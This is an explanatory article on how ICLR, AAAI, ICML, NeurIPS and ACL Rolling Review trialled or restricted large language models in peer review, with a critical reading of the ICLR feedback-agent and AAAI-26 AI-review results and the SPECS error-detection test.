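# Conference trials of AI assistance in peer review

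## Why conferences began testing AI in peer review

In peer review, independent experts judge research before a journal or conference publishes it. The main outlets for artificial intelligence (AI) research are large annual conferences, including the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Since late 2024, several of them have tested large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text to read and write text, in their own reviewing. ICLR sent some of its 2025 reviewers AI-written comments on their reviews. AAAI gave every paper that reached full review for its 2026 conference, AAAI-26, one labelled review written by an AI system.

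Computer science papers usually reach their final publication at a conference, whereas in many other sciences a conference talk precedes a journal article. ICML and similar conferences review full papers rather than abstracts, and researchers often rank these conferences level with journals or higher, as Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) note in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. Acceptance therefore affects careers. ICLR's organizers point out in *Submission policies for ICLR 2027* that institutions use acceptance when they allocate jobs, tenure and grant money, and that policymakers and businesses who cannot assess the research themselves treat it as a mark of credibility.

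### From submission to decision

The steps are similar at all the big conferences, and NeurIPS describes them in its 2026 *Main Track Handbook*. Authors upload a PDF with at most nine pages of main text and no names on it. Reviewing is double-blind, so reviewers do not know who wrote the paper and authors do not know who reviewed it. Each reviewer summarizes the paper, discusses its strengths and weaknesses and lists questions for the authors. The reviewer then rates quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4, and gives an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

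An area chair, a senior researcher in charge of a batch of papers, reads the reviews and tells the authors which points could still change the outcome. The authors answer in a rebuttal of up to 10,000 characters per review, but they may not revise the paper at this stage. After a discussion, the area chair recommends acceptance or rejection. A senior area chair checks that different chairs apply the same standard, and the program chairs, who run the process, go through the proposed decisions.

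AAAI reviews papers in two phases. For AAAI-26, it assigned each paper three reviewers, called program committee members, and one senior program committee member to lead the discussion. AAAI could reject papers with overwhelmingly negative reviews after the first phase, so reviewers could give the rest more attention.

According to the ICLR organizers, reviewers judge whether a paper's claims are correct and whether they matter. Correctness is mostly objective but can take a huge amount of work to check, while significance is a matter of the community's taste.

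### The growth in submissions

Reviewers are unpaid, and most are graduate students, postdocs and junior professors, as Verma (2026) writes in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* The number of papers they face has grown quickly. ICLR's submissions rose by 47% in 2024 and by another 61% in 2025, according to Zou in *Assisting ICLR 2025 reviewers with feedback*. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, put the increase at 3,422 submissions in 2022 to 11,672 in 2025. The 2026 conference had 19,525 valid submissions. ICLR (2026) reported in *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* that 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews of these submissions, a little over four per reviewer, and that the conference accepted 5,355 of them, or 27.4%.

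ICML grew from 6,538 submissions in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. NeurIPS had just over 9,000 in 2020. Its main track had 21,575 in 2025, according to *NeurIPS 2025 Decision Storm*, a forum post by a user called root. AAAI's initial submissions doubled in one year, from about 15,000 to more than 30,000, although only 22,977 went on to full review. Its program chairs later said they had worried when the count passed 30,000, because one small problem could now cascade into something unmanageable.

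AAAI was able to recruit enough reviewers for 2026. Its committee had more than 28,000 members, nearly three times the previous year's, and grew faster than submissions. But in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), the team behind the AAAI pilot, write that recruiting on this scale draws in more and more inexperienced researchers while deadlines get tighter. The ICLR organizers make the same point about the field as a whole: when newcomers far outnumber experts, there may not be enough qualified reviewers for everything people want to publish. About 20% of ICLR 2026 submissions had no author on the list of qualified reviewers. Much of the growth in submissions came before capable AI writing tools, but AI-written papers that take little effort to produce now add to it.

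### Bans, and what reviewers did anyway

Most large computer science conferences either forbid reviewers to use a language model or allow it only for limited purposes such as polishing prose. The Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR) adopted one of the strictest policies. According to Chen and colleagues, its 2025 rules barred reviewers from using language models for any part of writing or translating a review, and reviewers suspected of breaking the rules risked having their own submissions rejected.

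NeurIPS gives confidentiality as the first reason for its restrictions. Authors submit unpublished work in confidence, and a reviewer who pastes it into an outside chatbot shares it with a third party. NeurIPS adds that the field has only begun to learn where these tools improve reviewing and where they harm it. CVPR's ban also covered models run on the reviewer's own machine, which need not leak anything, so confidentiality cannot be the only reason for it. ICML's chairs were more concerned about judgement. In *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) said their top priority was that reviewers should not delegate the evaluation of papers. Some senior researchers had warned them that delegation produces worse reviews and makes authors trust the process less.

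Many reviewers used the tools regardless. Kim and colleagues cite an early estimate by Liang and colleagues that LLMs could have substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of review text at several major computer science conferences. IOP Publishing, a physics publisher, does not let reviewers write reports with generative AI. In its 2025 survey of 348 researchers, about a third said they used AI tools to support their reviewing, but most said they would be uncomfortable if AI assessed their own papers (Feetham-Walker, 2025, *How is AI used in peer review?*). The publisher Frontiers surveyed 1,645 researchers in May and June 2025 and found that 53% of reviewers used AI, though that figure does not separate permitted from forbidden use (Frontiers, 2025, *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace*).

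Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, ran its detector on the public reviews for ICLR 2026. It classed 15,899 of them, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half (Emi, 2025, *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*). The company has an interest in a high number, but when it ran the same detector on reviews from 2022 as a control, the detector classed none as fully AI-generated. False alarms are therefore unlikely to account for much of the 21%.

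It is harder to say how many of these reviewers broke a rule. In 2026, ICLR allowed LLM help if reviewers disclosed it and took responsibility for the content, and warned only that generating a whole review might breach its code of ethics. Detectors also cannot show whether the opinions in a generated text came from the reviewer's own notes. Emi argues that often they did not, because reviews with more AI text gave higher scores, which should not happen if the model only reworded the reviewer's judgment. That is suggestive, but reviewers who rely on AI may also be less critical readers to begin with.

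After banning LLMs outright the year before, ICML tried a compromise for 2026 with two policies. The conservative policy prohibited LLMs. The permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand a paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to find strengths and weaknesses or draft the review. Authors could require the conservative policy, and reviewers stated which policy they preferred. The chairs had rejected a uniform rule because their surveys suggested that any single policy would alienate a large part of the community, and about 40% of respondents said that a ban on writing help would hamper them or might make them stop reviewing. The surveys were small (150 and 74 replies) and overstated the demand for a ban. About half of the respondents said that as authors they would require the conservative policy, but authors required it for 29.4% of main-track papers.

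Letting reviewers choose a policy did not ensure that they followed it. In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of responding reviewers under the conservative policy told Kim and colleagues that they had used an LLM, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy reported at least one use it disallowed. They often cited workload or uncertainty about what was allowed. The chairs caught far fewer violators, identifying 795 offending reviews, about 1% of all reviews at the conference, by 506 people who had agreed to use no LLM. They then rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of these reviewers, according to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026).

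ICML also randomly assigned some of its papers and reviewers to the two policies. The policy made almost no difference to scores or acceptance rates (27.0% and 26.5%). Because so many people under both policies ignored the rules, this is evidence about the effect of announcing a policy, not about how LLM use affects a review.

Other venues have since adopted partial restrictions. In 2026, NeurIPS barred main-track reviewers from using any LLM except one supplied by the conference, which they could use only on certain papers. Its evaluations and datasets track kept a total ban. ICLR 2027 permits limited help, but reviewers who use it must also submit the assessment they first wrote unaided and their exchanges with the model. A substantial mismatch between that first assessment and the final review counts as misrepresentation under ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*.

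### The organizers' case for official trials

James Zou, an associate program chair of ICLR 2025, announced the first of the two trials in October 2024, before most of these measurements existed. He argued that the growing number of papers puts more demands on reviewers and makes the quality of reviews inconsistent. Zou's team had gone through public complaints and reviews from earlier years to find common faults, and planned a system that would flag three of them: vague comments that authors cannot act on, questions that the paper may already answer, and unprofessional remarks. Only a random subset of reviews would get the AI feedback, so that the organizers could measure its effect.

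AAAI followed on 16 May 2025 with a broader plan, in which an LLM would write an additional review in the first phase and summarize the reviewers' discussion for the senior program committee member. *AAAI Launches AI-Powered Peer Review Assessment System* (AAAI, 2025) listed both efficiency and rigor as goals. AAAI's president, Stephen Smith, called the pilot "a careful, measured approach", and the association promised to publish an analysis of the results before deciding what role the technology should have. Biswas and colleagues later added that existing studies had mostly tested AI reviews on old papers or artificial benchmarks, so it was unclear whether the reviews would be useful in a live process.

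The private use described above strengthens the case for open testing. When a reviewer quietly consults a chatbot, nobody else knows which model it was or which criticisms came from it, and there is no comparison group. An official trial can provide that information and a comparison group.

Both organizations set limits in advance, which the table compares.

| | ICLR 2025 | AAAI-26 |
|---|---|---|
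| Human reviewers | AI replaces none | AI replaces none |
| What the AI writes | Optional comments to the reviewer; no reviews, no edits | One extra review per paper; summaries of discussions |
| Who sees it | The reviewer and the program chairs | Authors, reviewers and chairs see the review |
| Scores | Only from humans | No numerical ratings from the AI |
| Acceptance or rejection | Humans decide; AI comments play no part | Humans decide; no automated decisions |

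AAAI also promised that nobody would train a model on the papers. In its *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025), AAAI said the system would receive only the anonymous PDF and that senior program committee members would be responsible for removing harmful content.

The promise that AI would not make decisions is weaker at AAAI than at ICLR. ICLR area chairs never saw the AI's comments, which could affect a decision only if a reviewer chose to act on them. Area chairs at AAAI could read the AI review while they weighed a paper, so it could influence a decision without making it. Because both trials also promised to replace nobody, neither relieved anyone of reviewing, and both gave people more to read, even though overload was the main argument for them. They directly tested whether AI could make reviewing better, and any saving of labor would have to come later.

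NeurIPS has set up an experiment in which an AI system answers reviewers' questions, rather than commenting on reviews or writing them. For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS planned to randomly assign participating reviewers, for each paper, to work unaided, chat freely with an LLM, or chat with one under more structured guidance. Area chairs would then assess the reviews without knowing which condition applied.

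The three uses differ in when the AI's opinion arrives. ICLR's reviewers received AI comments after they had reached a judgement and written it down. AAAI's AI review was a separate, labelled document that a reader could discount. A chat happens while the reviewer is still deciding, and its effect on the verdict depends on what the reviewer asks. Reviewers who ask what is wrong with the paper hand over a good part of the judgement, while those who only ask what a term means keep it. ICML's permissive policy allowed questions about terms but not about what is wrong with the paper.

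## ICLR 2025: AI comments on reviewers' reviews

ICLR's trial ran from 15 October to 12 November 2024, while reviewers were submitting reviews for the 2025 conference and could still edit them. A system called the Review Feedback Agent analysed a random half of the reviews and privately sent their writers suggested improvements. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) describe how the system worked and what it changed. All nine of them either built the system or helped to chair the conference, so they were evaluating their own project.

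### How the agent worked

The agent looked for the three faults that Zou had announced: vague criticism, points that the paper already answers, and unprofessional remarks. Under the agent's instructions, a reviewer avoids vagueness by saying where in the paper a problem occurs, what it is and why it matters, and by giving an example of the problem and of something that would resolve it. A reviewer who finds a paper unoriginal should also name the closest earlier work and explain the similarities.

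The process started one hour after a reviewer submitted a review, which left the reviewer time to fix typos. The system took the text of the paper and the written parts of the review, but not the scores. It then made five calls to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in June 2024. The team had preferred it to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash in a blind comparison.

1. Two "actors" separately drafted comments on the review from the same checklist. The team used two in order to get more varied suggestions.
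2. An aggregator merged the two lists and kept the better version wherever they overlapped.
3. A critic compared every quotation and factual claim with the paper, corrected or deleted errors, and removed nitpicks and empty praise.
4. A formatter paired each remaining comment with the reviewer's sentence that had prompted it.

The system then ran four automated reliability tests on the feedback before showing it to the reviewer. Feedback failed if it merely praised the reviewer, addressed the authors by mistake, repeated what the reviewer had already written, or had the wrong format. If it failed, the system ran the whole process once more, and posted nothing if the second attempt also failed. Over 96% of the feedback passed. The process took about a minute and cost about 50 cents per review, or roughly $11,000 for the trial.

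None of the four tests checks whether a comment is true. Thakkar and colleagues credit the tests with reducing the risk of hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up), but it was the critic, itself a language model, that checked for them. They report no error rate for the comments that reached reviewers.

The agent's instructions made it cautious. They stated that most reviewers' comments are already clear enough, limited the agent to one or two sentences per comment, and barred it from adding new criticisms. It could tell a reviewer that the paper already answered a point only if it was certain and could quote the passage, so it rarely did. Nearly half of its comments asked reviewers to clarify a concern about methods, and most of the rest also asked for more detail. The trial therefore provides a good deal of evidence about vague reviews, but little about whether AI can correct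 a reviewer who has misread a paper.

In one of the rarer cases, a reviewer had asked, "How is the performance on Llama?", referring to Meta's family of language models. The agent replied that a table in the paper appeared to give results for Llama 2-7B, and asked whether this answered the question or the reviewer meant something else. The reviewer changed the question to "How is the performance on Llama3 with the alpaca dataset?" The authors could now see which experiment the reviewer wanted, and did not have to use part of their rebuttal to point to the table.

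Other revisions took less thought. One reviewer complained that a paper tested its method on only one visual task, image classification. The agent offered two sample questions about extending the method to other tasks, and the reviewer pasted both into the review word for word. ICLR had promised that the agent would not write reviews, but some of its text reached the authors as the reviewer's own. The authors could not tell, because the agent's feedback was private.

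### Who received feedback

Before reviewing began, the organizers randomly split the papers into three equal groups. They selected no reviews for feedback in the first group, half of each paper's reviews in the second, and all reviews in the third. The 11,553 papers had 22,467 selected reviews and 22,364 controls. Selected reviewers knew that a language model had written the comments.

Random selection makes the two groups comparable as wholes, but reviewers who acted on the feedback may still differ from those who ignored it. In both groups, for example, reviewers who submitted well before the deadline were more likely to update their reviews, and they may be more conscientious in other ways too. The intention-to-treat results are therefore the most reliable, because they compare everyone selected with everyone not selected, including those selected who received no feedback.

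Of the selected reviews, 18,946 (84%) received feedback. The agent found nothing to improve in 2,692 others, and its comments on the remaining 829 failed the reliability tests. Thakkar and colleagues give the share with feedback as 42.3% and the share without as less than 8%, but both figures are percentages of all reviews at the conference. The correct share of selected reviews without feedback is 15.7%. These errors do not change the measured effects, but they understate how much the reviews without feedback dilute those effects.

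### What changed

The table gives the main comparisons between the randomized groups. For acceptance, the control column covers papers with no selected review, and the other column covers papers with at least one.

| | Control | Selected for feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth of the review before the rebuttal | 7 words | 21 words |
| Average length of the authors' rebuttal | 807 words | 855 words |
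| Average length of the reviewer's replies | 110 words | 116 words |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

Reviews selected for feedback grew by 21 words on average instead of 7, so selection made them 14 words longer. Thakkar and colleagues also call this a 200% increase, which refers to the growth, not the length of the review. If the whole effect came from the reviews that actually got feedback, it amounts to about 17 words for each of them. Reviewers who updated after getting feedback added 80 words on average, but they were a self-selected minority, and some of them would have revised anyway.

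The main result on updating has a similar problem. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% updated their reviews, against 9.4% of controls. This gap of 17 percentage points compares recipients with the entire control group, which includes authors of well-written reviews that the agent would not have commented on. Among all reviewers selected for feedback, whether or not they received it, at least 22.4% updated. The figure would be 23.9% if those who received none updated as often as controls did. The gap is then 13 to 14.5 points, which is still a large effect for optional feedback on a finished review.

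Reviewers adopted 12,222 of the agent's 69,836 suggestions, about 17.5%. Those who updated their reviews adopted roughly two-thirds of the suggestions they received. Claude 3.5 Sonnet counted the adopted suggestions, and the team checked its count against 222 hand-labeled suggestions. The team then attributed most of the disagreements to their own labeling mistakes, which is a lenient way to grade a model, but even by the original labels the count was only about 8% too high. The adoption figure is therefore fairly solid. A minority of reviewers found many of the suggestions worth using, but more than four out of five suggestions had no visible effect.

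Authors' responses to selected reviews were 6% longer, and reviewers' replies were 5.5% longer. Both differences are statistically significant and compare the full randomized groups. Thakkar and colleagues read them as signs of engagement and suggest that clearer reviews let authors respond in more detail. This is plausible, but the agent also encouraged reviewers to ask for more experiments, comparisons and explanations, which take more words to answer. Longer rebuttals also mean more work for authors, who have a few weeks to answer several reviewers. Thakkar and colleagues also conclude that both authors and reviewers were more satisfied, although they report no measure of satisfaction.

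Average scores did not change more in the feedback group than in the control group, either before or during the rebuttal, and the difference in acceptance rates was not significant. Zou and Thakkar's summary for the conference blog, *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, describes this as consistent with the aim of improving the discussion without arguing for or against a paper. It is, but the test was not very sensitive. With roughly 3,850 papers in one group and 7,700 in the other, the margin of error on the difference in acceptance rates is a little under two percentage points either way. The data are consistent with no effect, but also with a three-point rise in the acceptance rate, which would mean more than 300 additional accepted papers at a conference of this size.

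### Whether the reviews got better

Only one part of the trial had people judge the quality of the reviews. Two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. The team took these 100 from reviews that had received three or four suggestions and whose writers had adopted more than 60% of them. Nearly three quarters of the reviewers who received feedback did not update their reviews, so those reviews could not be included. Zou and Thakkar summarize the result as the feedback having improved quality in 89% of cases, but the 100 reviews were not a sample of all cases.

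The figure bears only on the narrower question of whether a review improves when its writer takes most of the advice. It probably does, but people often improve a text when they return to it for any reason. The team did not run the same comparison on the 2,103 control reviews whose writers revised them without AI feedback. That would have shown how much of the improvement came from the advice and how much from a second look.

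Length complicates the judgement further, because people tend to rate long reviews highly even when the extra words are worthless. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, tested this at NeurIPS 2022. They padded ten reviews with filler, for example by copying in the paper's abstract or repeating the summary under other headings. This raised the average length from 268 to 755 words without adding content. They then randomly gave each of 458 reviewers and area chairs either the original or the padded version of one review, always for a paper that person had not handled.

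The padded reviews averaged 4.29 on a seven-point scale, and the originals 3.73. A randomly chosen rating of a padded review was higher than a rating of its original 64% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with the 50% expected if length made no difference. Evaluators gave the padded versions higher marks not only for coverage but also for constructiveness and for how well the reviewer had supported the criticisms. In a later abstract of the study, Goldberg and colleagues cite the ICLR trial and warn that this bias toward length can distort how effective language models appear to be in peer review.

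It is hard to say how much of the 89% this explains. The padding nearly tripled the length of the reviews, whereas the ICLR reviewers who updated their reviews added 80 words on average, often with real content. For example, one reviewer had objected only that a paper's theorems rest on a strong assumption. After the agent asked why that was a problem, the reviewer cited two earlier papers that go beyond the assumption and asked what made it difficult to do the same here. But when judges compare two versions of the same review, a slight preference for detail may decide many close calls. The NeurIPS evaluators also often disagreed with each other about which of two reviews was better (in 28% to 32% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%), so the verdicts of two judges are weak evidence for a general claim.

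Thakkar and colleagues cite the length study as a reason to consider language models as less biased judges of reviews. But Goldberg and colleagues point to several studies in which language models also favored longer answers.

Zou had announced a survey of authors, reviewers and area chairs for after the decisions, but the trial paper reports no results from it. Authors' answers would not have settled the matter either, because authors are poor judges of the reviews they receive. Goldberg and colleagues matched pairs of reviews that outsiders had rated about equally, and found that authors scored the one recommending acceptance 1.4 points higher than the one recommending rejection.

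### What reviewers thought of it

The best evidence on reviewers' opinions comes from a study done outside the conference. Chen and colleagues at University College London surveyed 51 people who had received the feedback, interviewed nine of them, and presented the results at CHI 2026, the leading conference on human-computer interaction.

The ratings were lukewarm. On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents gave an average of 4.51 to the statement that the feedback was relevant and 4.49 to the statement that they would use such a tool again, both significantly above the neutral value of 4. The averages for "constructive" (3.88) and "useful" (4.24) were not significantly different from neutral. Respondents did not feel less responsible for their reviews. With ten statements and only 51 respondents, even the two positive results are not strong evidence.

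The interviews help to explain the ratings. Some reviewers appreciated reminders to be polite or to tell authors which part of a paper was unclear, but most found the comments generic. One compared them to a checklist, and another complained that a tool that asks for more detail should explain how to provide it. This follows fairly directly from the team's instructions to the agent, which were to keep its comments short and not add ideas of its own. Reviewers wanted help with the parts of reviewing they found hard, such as finding related work or understanding a paper outside their specialty, but the agent mostly offered help with wording. Several also disliked being criticized after they had finished. Chen and colleagues conclude that reviewers could agree that the tool had improved their reviews and still not find it helpful.

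More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise their reviews. The correlation was modest (−0.30) and could be a chance finding, because the researchers examined several background factors and only this one was significant. It does fit what interviewees said about trusting their own judgement. If it holds up, this kind of feedback mainly influences newer reviewers, who may need it most now that conferences recruit so many of them.

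These 51 people are not typical of ICLR's reviewers. They volunteered through mailing lists, social media and flyers in return for a £5 voucher. Most were students, and 88% were men. They were also more than twice as likely as recipients in the trial to have revised their reviews, with 57% saying they had done so. Chen and colleagues suspect that people skeptical of AI stayed away. If so, reviewers as a whole may have liked the tool even less than the ratings show.

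### A similar tool at ACL Rolling Review

ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing service of the main computational linguistics conferences, began offering its reviewers a comparable tool, REVAS, in March 2026. Researchers at TU Darmstadt in Germany and MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, developed it. According to ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026), reviewers can paste in the weaknesses section of a draft review and get comments on whether each point is specific, verifiable and useful to the authors. Since May, REVAS has also checked for 10 of the 17 lazy arguments listed in the service's guidelines, such as dismissing a method as too simple or results as unsurprising; the REVAS website now lists 13.

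REVAS differs from ICLR's agent in ways that address some of the reviewers' complaints. Reviewers go to REVAS themselves, before they submit, and can revise and check again as often as they like. The tool runs on the universities' own computers and by default does not receive the paper. This protects confidentiality, but REVAS cannot detect when the paper already answers a reviewer's question unless the reviewer uses a newer option to attach it.

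The results so far are limited. In March, REVAS flagged 209 comments in 120 reviews, and the reviews scored better overall after the reviewers edited them. But REVAS also did the scoring, and reviewers who revise a review until a program stops flagging it will nearly always get a better score from that program, whether or not the paper's authors find the review more useful. There was also no control group.

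For the May round, ACL Rolling Review planned to check whether authors file fewer or different complaints about their reviews, which would at least be a measure that doesn't come from the tool itself. It does not appear to have published the results. Given what Goldberg and colleagues found, complaints will partly reflect whether authors liked the verdict. And because reviewers choose whether to use REVAS, a lower complaint rate among its users could just mean that careful reviewers are more likely to try it.

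## AAAI-26: an AI review for every paper

AAAI's system reviewed all 22,977 papers that reached full review for AAAI-26, whose review process ran from August to November 2025. ICLR's agent and REVAS, by contrast, comment on what a reviewer has written. Biswas and colleagues describe the AAAI trial as the first conference-wide study of AI reviews on live submissions. As at ICLR, the people who evaluated the system had also built it. They used a model from OpenAI, which sponsored the conference and donated the computing credits.

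### How the system wrote a review

The model was GPT-5, OpenAI's most capable model at the time. In early tests, it misread equations and tables when it had only the PDF, so the team also converted each paper into structured text with olmOCR, a text-recognition program, and gave the model both versions. The model went through each paper in five stages, and each stage could draw on the results of the earlier ones.

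1. **Story:** whether the paper identifies a real gap in earlier work, and whether its evidence supports the contribution it claims.
2. **Presentation:** whether a researcher can easily follow the text.
3. **Evaluations:** whether the datasets, measures, statistics and comparisons with other methods are adequate. The model could run Python code to check.
4. **Correctness:** whether the equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables contain errors, again with Python available.
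5. **Significance:** how the paper compares with related work, which the model looked up by web search.

GPT-5 then drafted a review, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims and factual mistakes, and wrote a final version that listed strengths, weaknesses and references but gave no score or recommendation. The model was told to ignore preprints during the web search, so it could miss very recent work that had not yet appeared in a journal or at a conference. The team has kept the exact prompts secret so that authors cannot tailor papers to them, which also means that outsiders cannot repeat the trial exactly.

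A second OpenAI model, o4-mini, screened the finished reviews for offensive or biased remarks, clues to the authors' identity and missing sections. The team read every review it flagged and found several papers that broke the anonymity rules. o4-mini was not given the papers, so it could not check whether the criticisms were true. The system relied mainly on GPT-5's critique of its own draft for that check.

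The team separately checked the references in a random sample of 100 reviews, which contained 1,356 citations. All of the cited works existed, whereas earlier language models often invented references. The only error was one wrong venue.

The team first put 30% of the papers through the five stages and inspected the results, then processed the rest. Generating all the reviews took less than 24 hours and cost under $1 per paper, or less than $23,000 in total. A large conference would therefore have the time and money to do the same.

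### Confidentiality

Like NeurIPS, AAAI tells its reviewers not to enter submissions into language models, citing confidentiality. Sending thousands of unpublished papers to OpenAI looks like the same breach of confidentiality on a much larger scale. AAAI's *Overview of the AI Review System* addresses this objection in a question about whether the pilot would violate the association's ethics code, which prohibits unjustified disclosure of information.

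AAAI answered that its provider, OpenAI, had guaranteed to keep the papers private and use them only for the reviews. Under the agreement, OpenAI did not log the papers or the model's output and held them only in temporary memory.

This answers the objection well as stated. The rule for reviewers exists because an ordinary chatbot account may not keep a paper confidential, and a contract can require a company to do so. Authors still had to trust an agreement between AAAI and a company that does its own AI research, and every paper that reached full review received an AI review. Later experiments at other conferences have asked authors for consent.

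### Who saw the review, and when

In Phase 1, each paper received an AI review and at least two human reviews. According to AAAI's instructions for reviewers, senior program committee members and area chairs could read the AI review as soon as the system generated it. They then recommended which papers should advance to Phase 2. Reviewers and authors saw the AI review later, either when AAAI rejected the paper in Phase 1 or, if the paper advanced, at the start of the rebuttal period.

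This order protected the reviewers' independence, because they wrote their own reviews before they could read the AI's. Afterwards they could revise their reviews and say whether they agreed with the AI's points, but they were not allowed to copy from it. They could also report problems with the AI review to the chairs, who could regenerate or remove it.

Phase 1 had less protection than Phase 2 against mistakes in the AI reviews. Authors whose papers AAAI rejected in Phase 1 received the AI review with the rejection and could not reply first. If the review contained a plausible but false criticism, the senior program committee member had to notice it without help from the authors, who know the paper best. In Phase 2, authors could rebut the AI review like any other review. The system did not respond, but the human reviewers could take the rebuttal into account.

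### What authors and reviewers thought

A paper's authors and committee members could fill in a questionnaire about each of its reviews, human or AI. They rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) and submitted 5,834 responses. On average, AI reviews scored better than human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest gap was for accurately identifying technical errors (0.67 points), followed by raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61), improving the presentation (0.54), improving the research design (0.49) and thoroughness (0.48).

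AI reviews did worse on the other three criteria. Respondents thought them more likely to overemphasize minor issues (by 0.38 points), to contain technical errors of their own (0.22) and to give wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). So the AI reviews appeared to make more errors as well as find more, but nobody checked either impression against the papers.

Of the respondents, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not, while 57.8% said they had expected the reviews to be useful. In addition, 55.6% said the reviews showed capabilities beyond what they had expected from AI.

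The AI review supplemented the human reviews, so what it added matters most. 34.4% of authors agreed that it raised important points the human reviews had omitted, and 37.6% disagreed. 46.6% of committee members said it found concerns that a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% said it overlooked points that a human would probably have caught. These answers support adding an AI review to human reviews much more strongly than they support replacing a human review with an AI one.

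The most common complaint in the 320 usable written comments was that the AI reviews judged a paper's novelty, significance and impact poorly. Others concerned nitpicking, excessive length and misreadings. In a forum thread opened by Joanne, *AAAI First to Pilots AI-Assisted Peer Review, Stirring Global Academia*, the user root, who had read five of the AI reviews, described an AI review that treated the lack of a renormalization step as a technical flaw when it might have been a design choice. Root thought that checking every such claim would take more time than reviewers have.

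### How far to trust the ratings

Respondents chose whether to take part, and few did. The 575 author responses about AI reviews cover at most 2.5% of the papers. One person could fill in questionnaires about several reviews, so the 5,834 responses may come from far fewer people. The significance tests treat every response as independent and therefore overstate the precision of the results. Everyone knew which reviews came from the AI. The AI reviews were also longer than many readers wanted, so the preference for long reviews that Goldberg and colleagues measured at NeurIPS may have raised the AI reviews' ratings for thoroughness.

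Another problem with the comparison is that it pools authors with committee members. Authors gave 29% of the responses about AI reviews but 65% of those about human reviews. If one group generally gives higher ratings, that alone can create a difference between the ratings of AI and human reviews. The last column of the table uses invented ratings to show how.

| | Responses on AI reviews | Responses on human reviews | Invented rating of every review |
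|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 575 | 2,500 | 0 |
| Committee members | 1,434 | 1,325 | 1 |

In this example, neither group sees any difference between AI and human reviews. But most of the ratings of AI reviews come from the more generous group, so the pooled average is 0.71 for AI reviews and 0.35 for human ones, a spurious advantage of more than a third of a point. If authors were the more generous group, pooling would give AI reviews an equally spurious disadvantage. A one-point gap between the groups is probably unrealistically large, but a half-point gap would still shift the result by 0.18, more than the reported difference for unhelpful suggestions.

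Biswas and colleagues also compared AI and human reviews separately for each group, which mostly removes the problem. The differences were consistently larger among authors than among committee members. Pooling therefore did not create the preference for AI reviews, but the pooled figures do not reliably show its size in either group. The committee figures still mix roles somewhat, because senior program committee members gave 33% of the committee's responses about human reviews and 8% of those about AI reviews.

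Authors may have preferred the AI reviews partly for reasons that had little to do with quality. Human reviews came with a score that could get the paper rejected, and Goldberg and colleagues found that authors tend to hold such scores against a review. The AI reviews had no score, so they gave less cause for resentment. Resentment can't be the whole explanation, since authors whose papers were accepted also rated the AI reviews as more thorough than the human ones. Still, committee members' ratings, which differed less between AI and human reviews, are probably the better guide to quality.

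### The effect on decisions

AAAI gave every paper in full review an AI review, so there was no control group, and nobody can tell whether the reviews changed which papers it accepted. AAAI could have withheld the AI reviews from a random group of papers, as ICLR did with its feedback.

The only evidence of whether the AI reviews influenced committee members is their own reports. Just 13.8% said that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% said that it had not. But 91% of the committee's responses about AI reviews came from ordinary reviewers, who saw the AI review only after writing their own and, for papers that AAAI rejected in Phase 1, only after the decision. Senior program committee members and area chairs, who had the AI review while deciding which papers should continue, gave only 129 responses. The 13.8% figure is therefore weak evidence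 of how the AI review affected those decisions, where it could have mattered most.

NeurIPS's 2026 experiment, which Joydeep Biswas also leads, tests chats between reviewers and a model, so it will not measure how a separate AI review affects the people who decide on papers either.

### The SPECS test

A survey cannot establish whether a review catches real errors, so the team also built a test called SPECS, after the initials of the five stages. They had GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, insert errors such as a missing comparison or a misinterpretation of the data into copies of 120 papers from AAAI's 2025 conference. This produced 783 altered papers with one inserted error each. The AAAI-26 system reviewed all of them, and the team compared its reviews with ones that a model wrote from a single prompt. A judge model decided whether each review had explicitly identified the inserted error.

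| Type of error | Number | Caught with a single prompt | Caught by the full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35.3% | 67.3% |
| Presentation | 173 | 41.6% | 56.6% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 51.6% | 75.5% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61.1% | 76.4% |
| Significance | 154 | 26.0% | 44.8% |
| All | 783 | 42.9% | 63.9% |

The full system did better on every type of error, and all the improvements were statistically significant. It was weakest on significance errors, which fits the written complaints in the survey. Part of that weakness arose when the system assembled the final reviews, which identified only 69 of the 154 errors, although the significance stage alone had caught 82.

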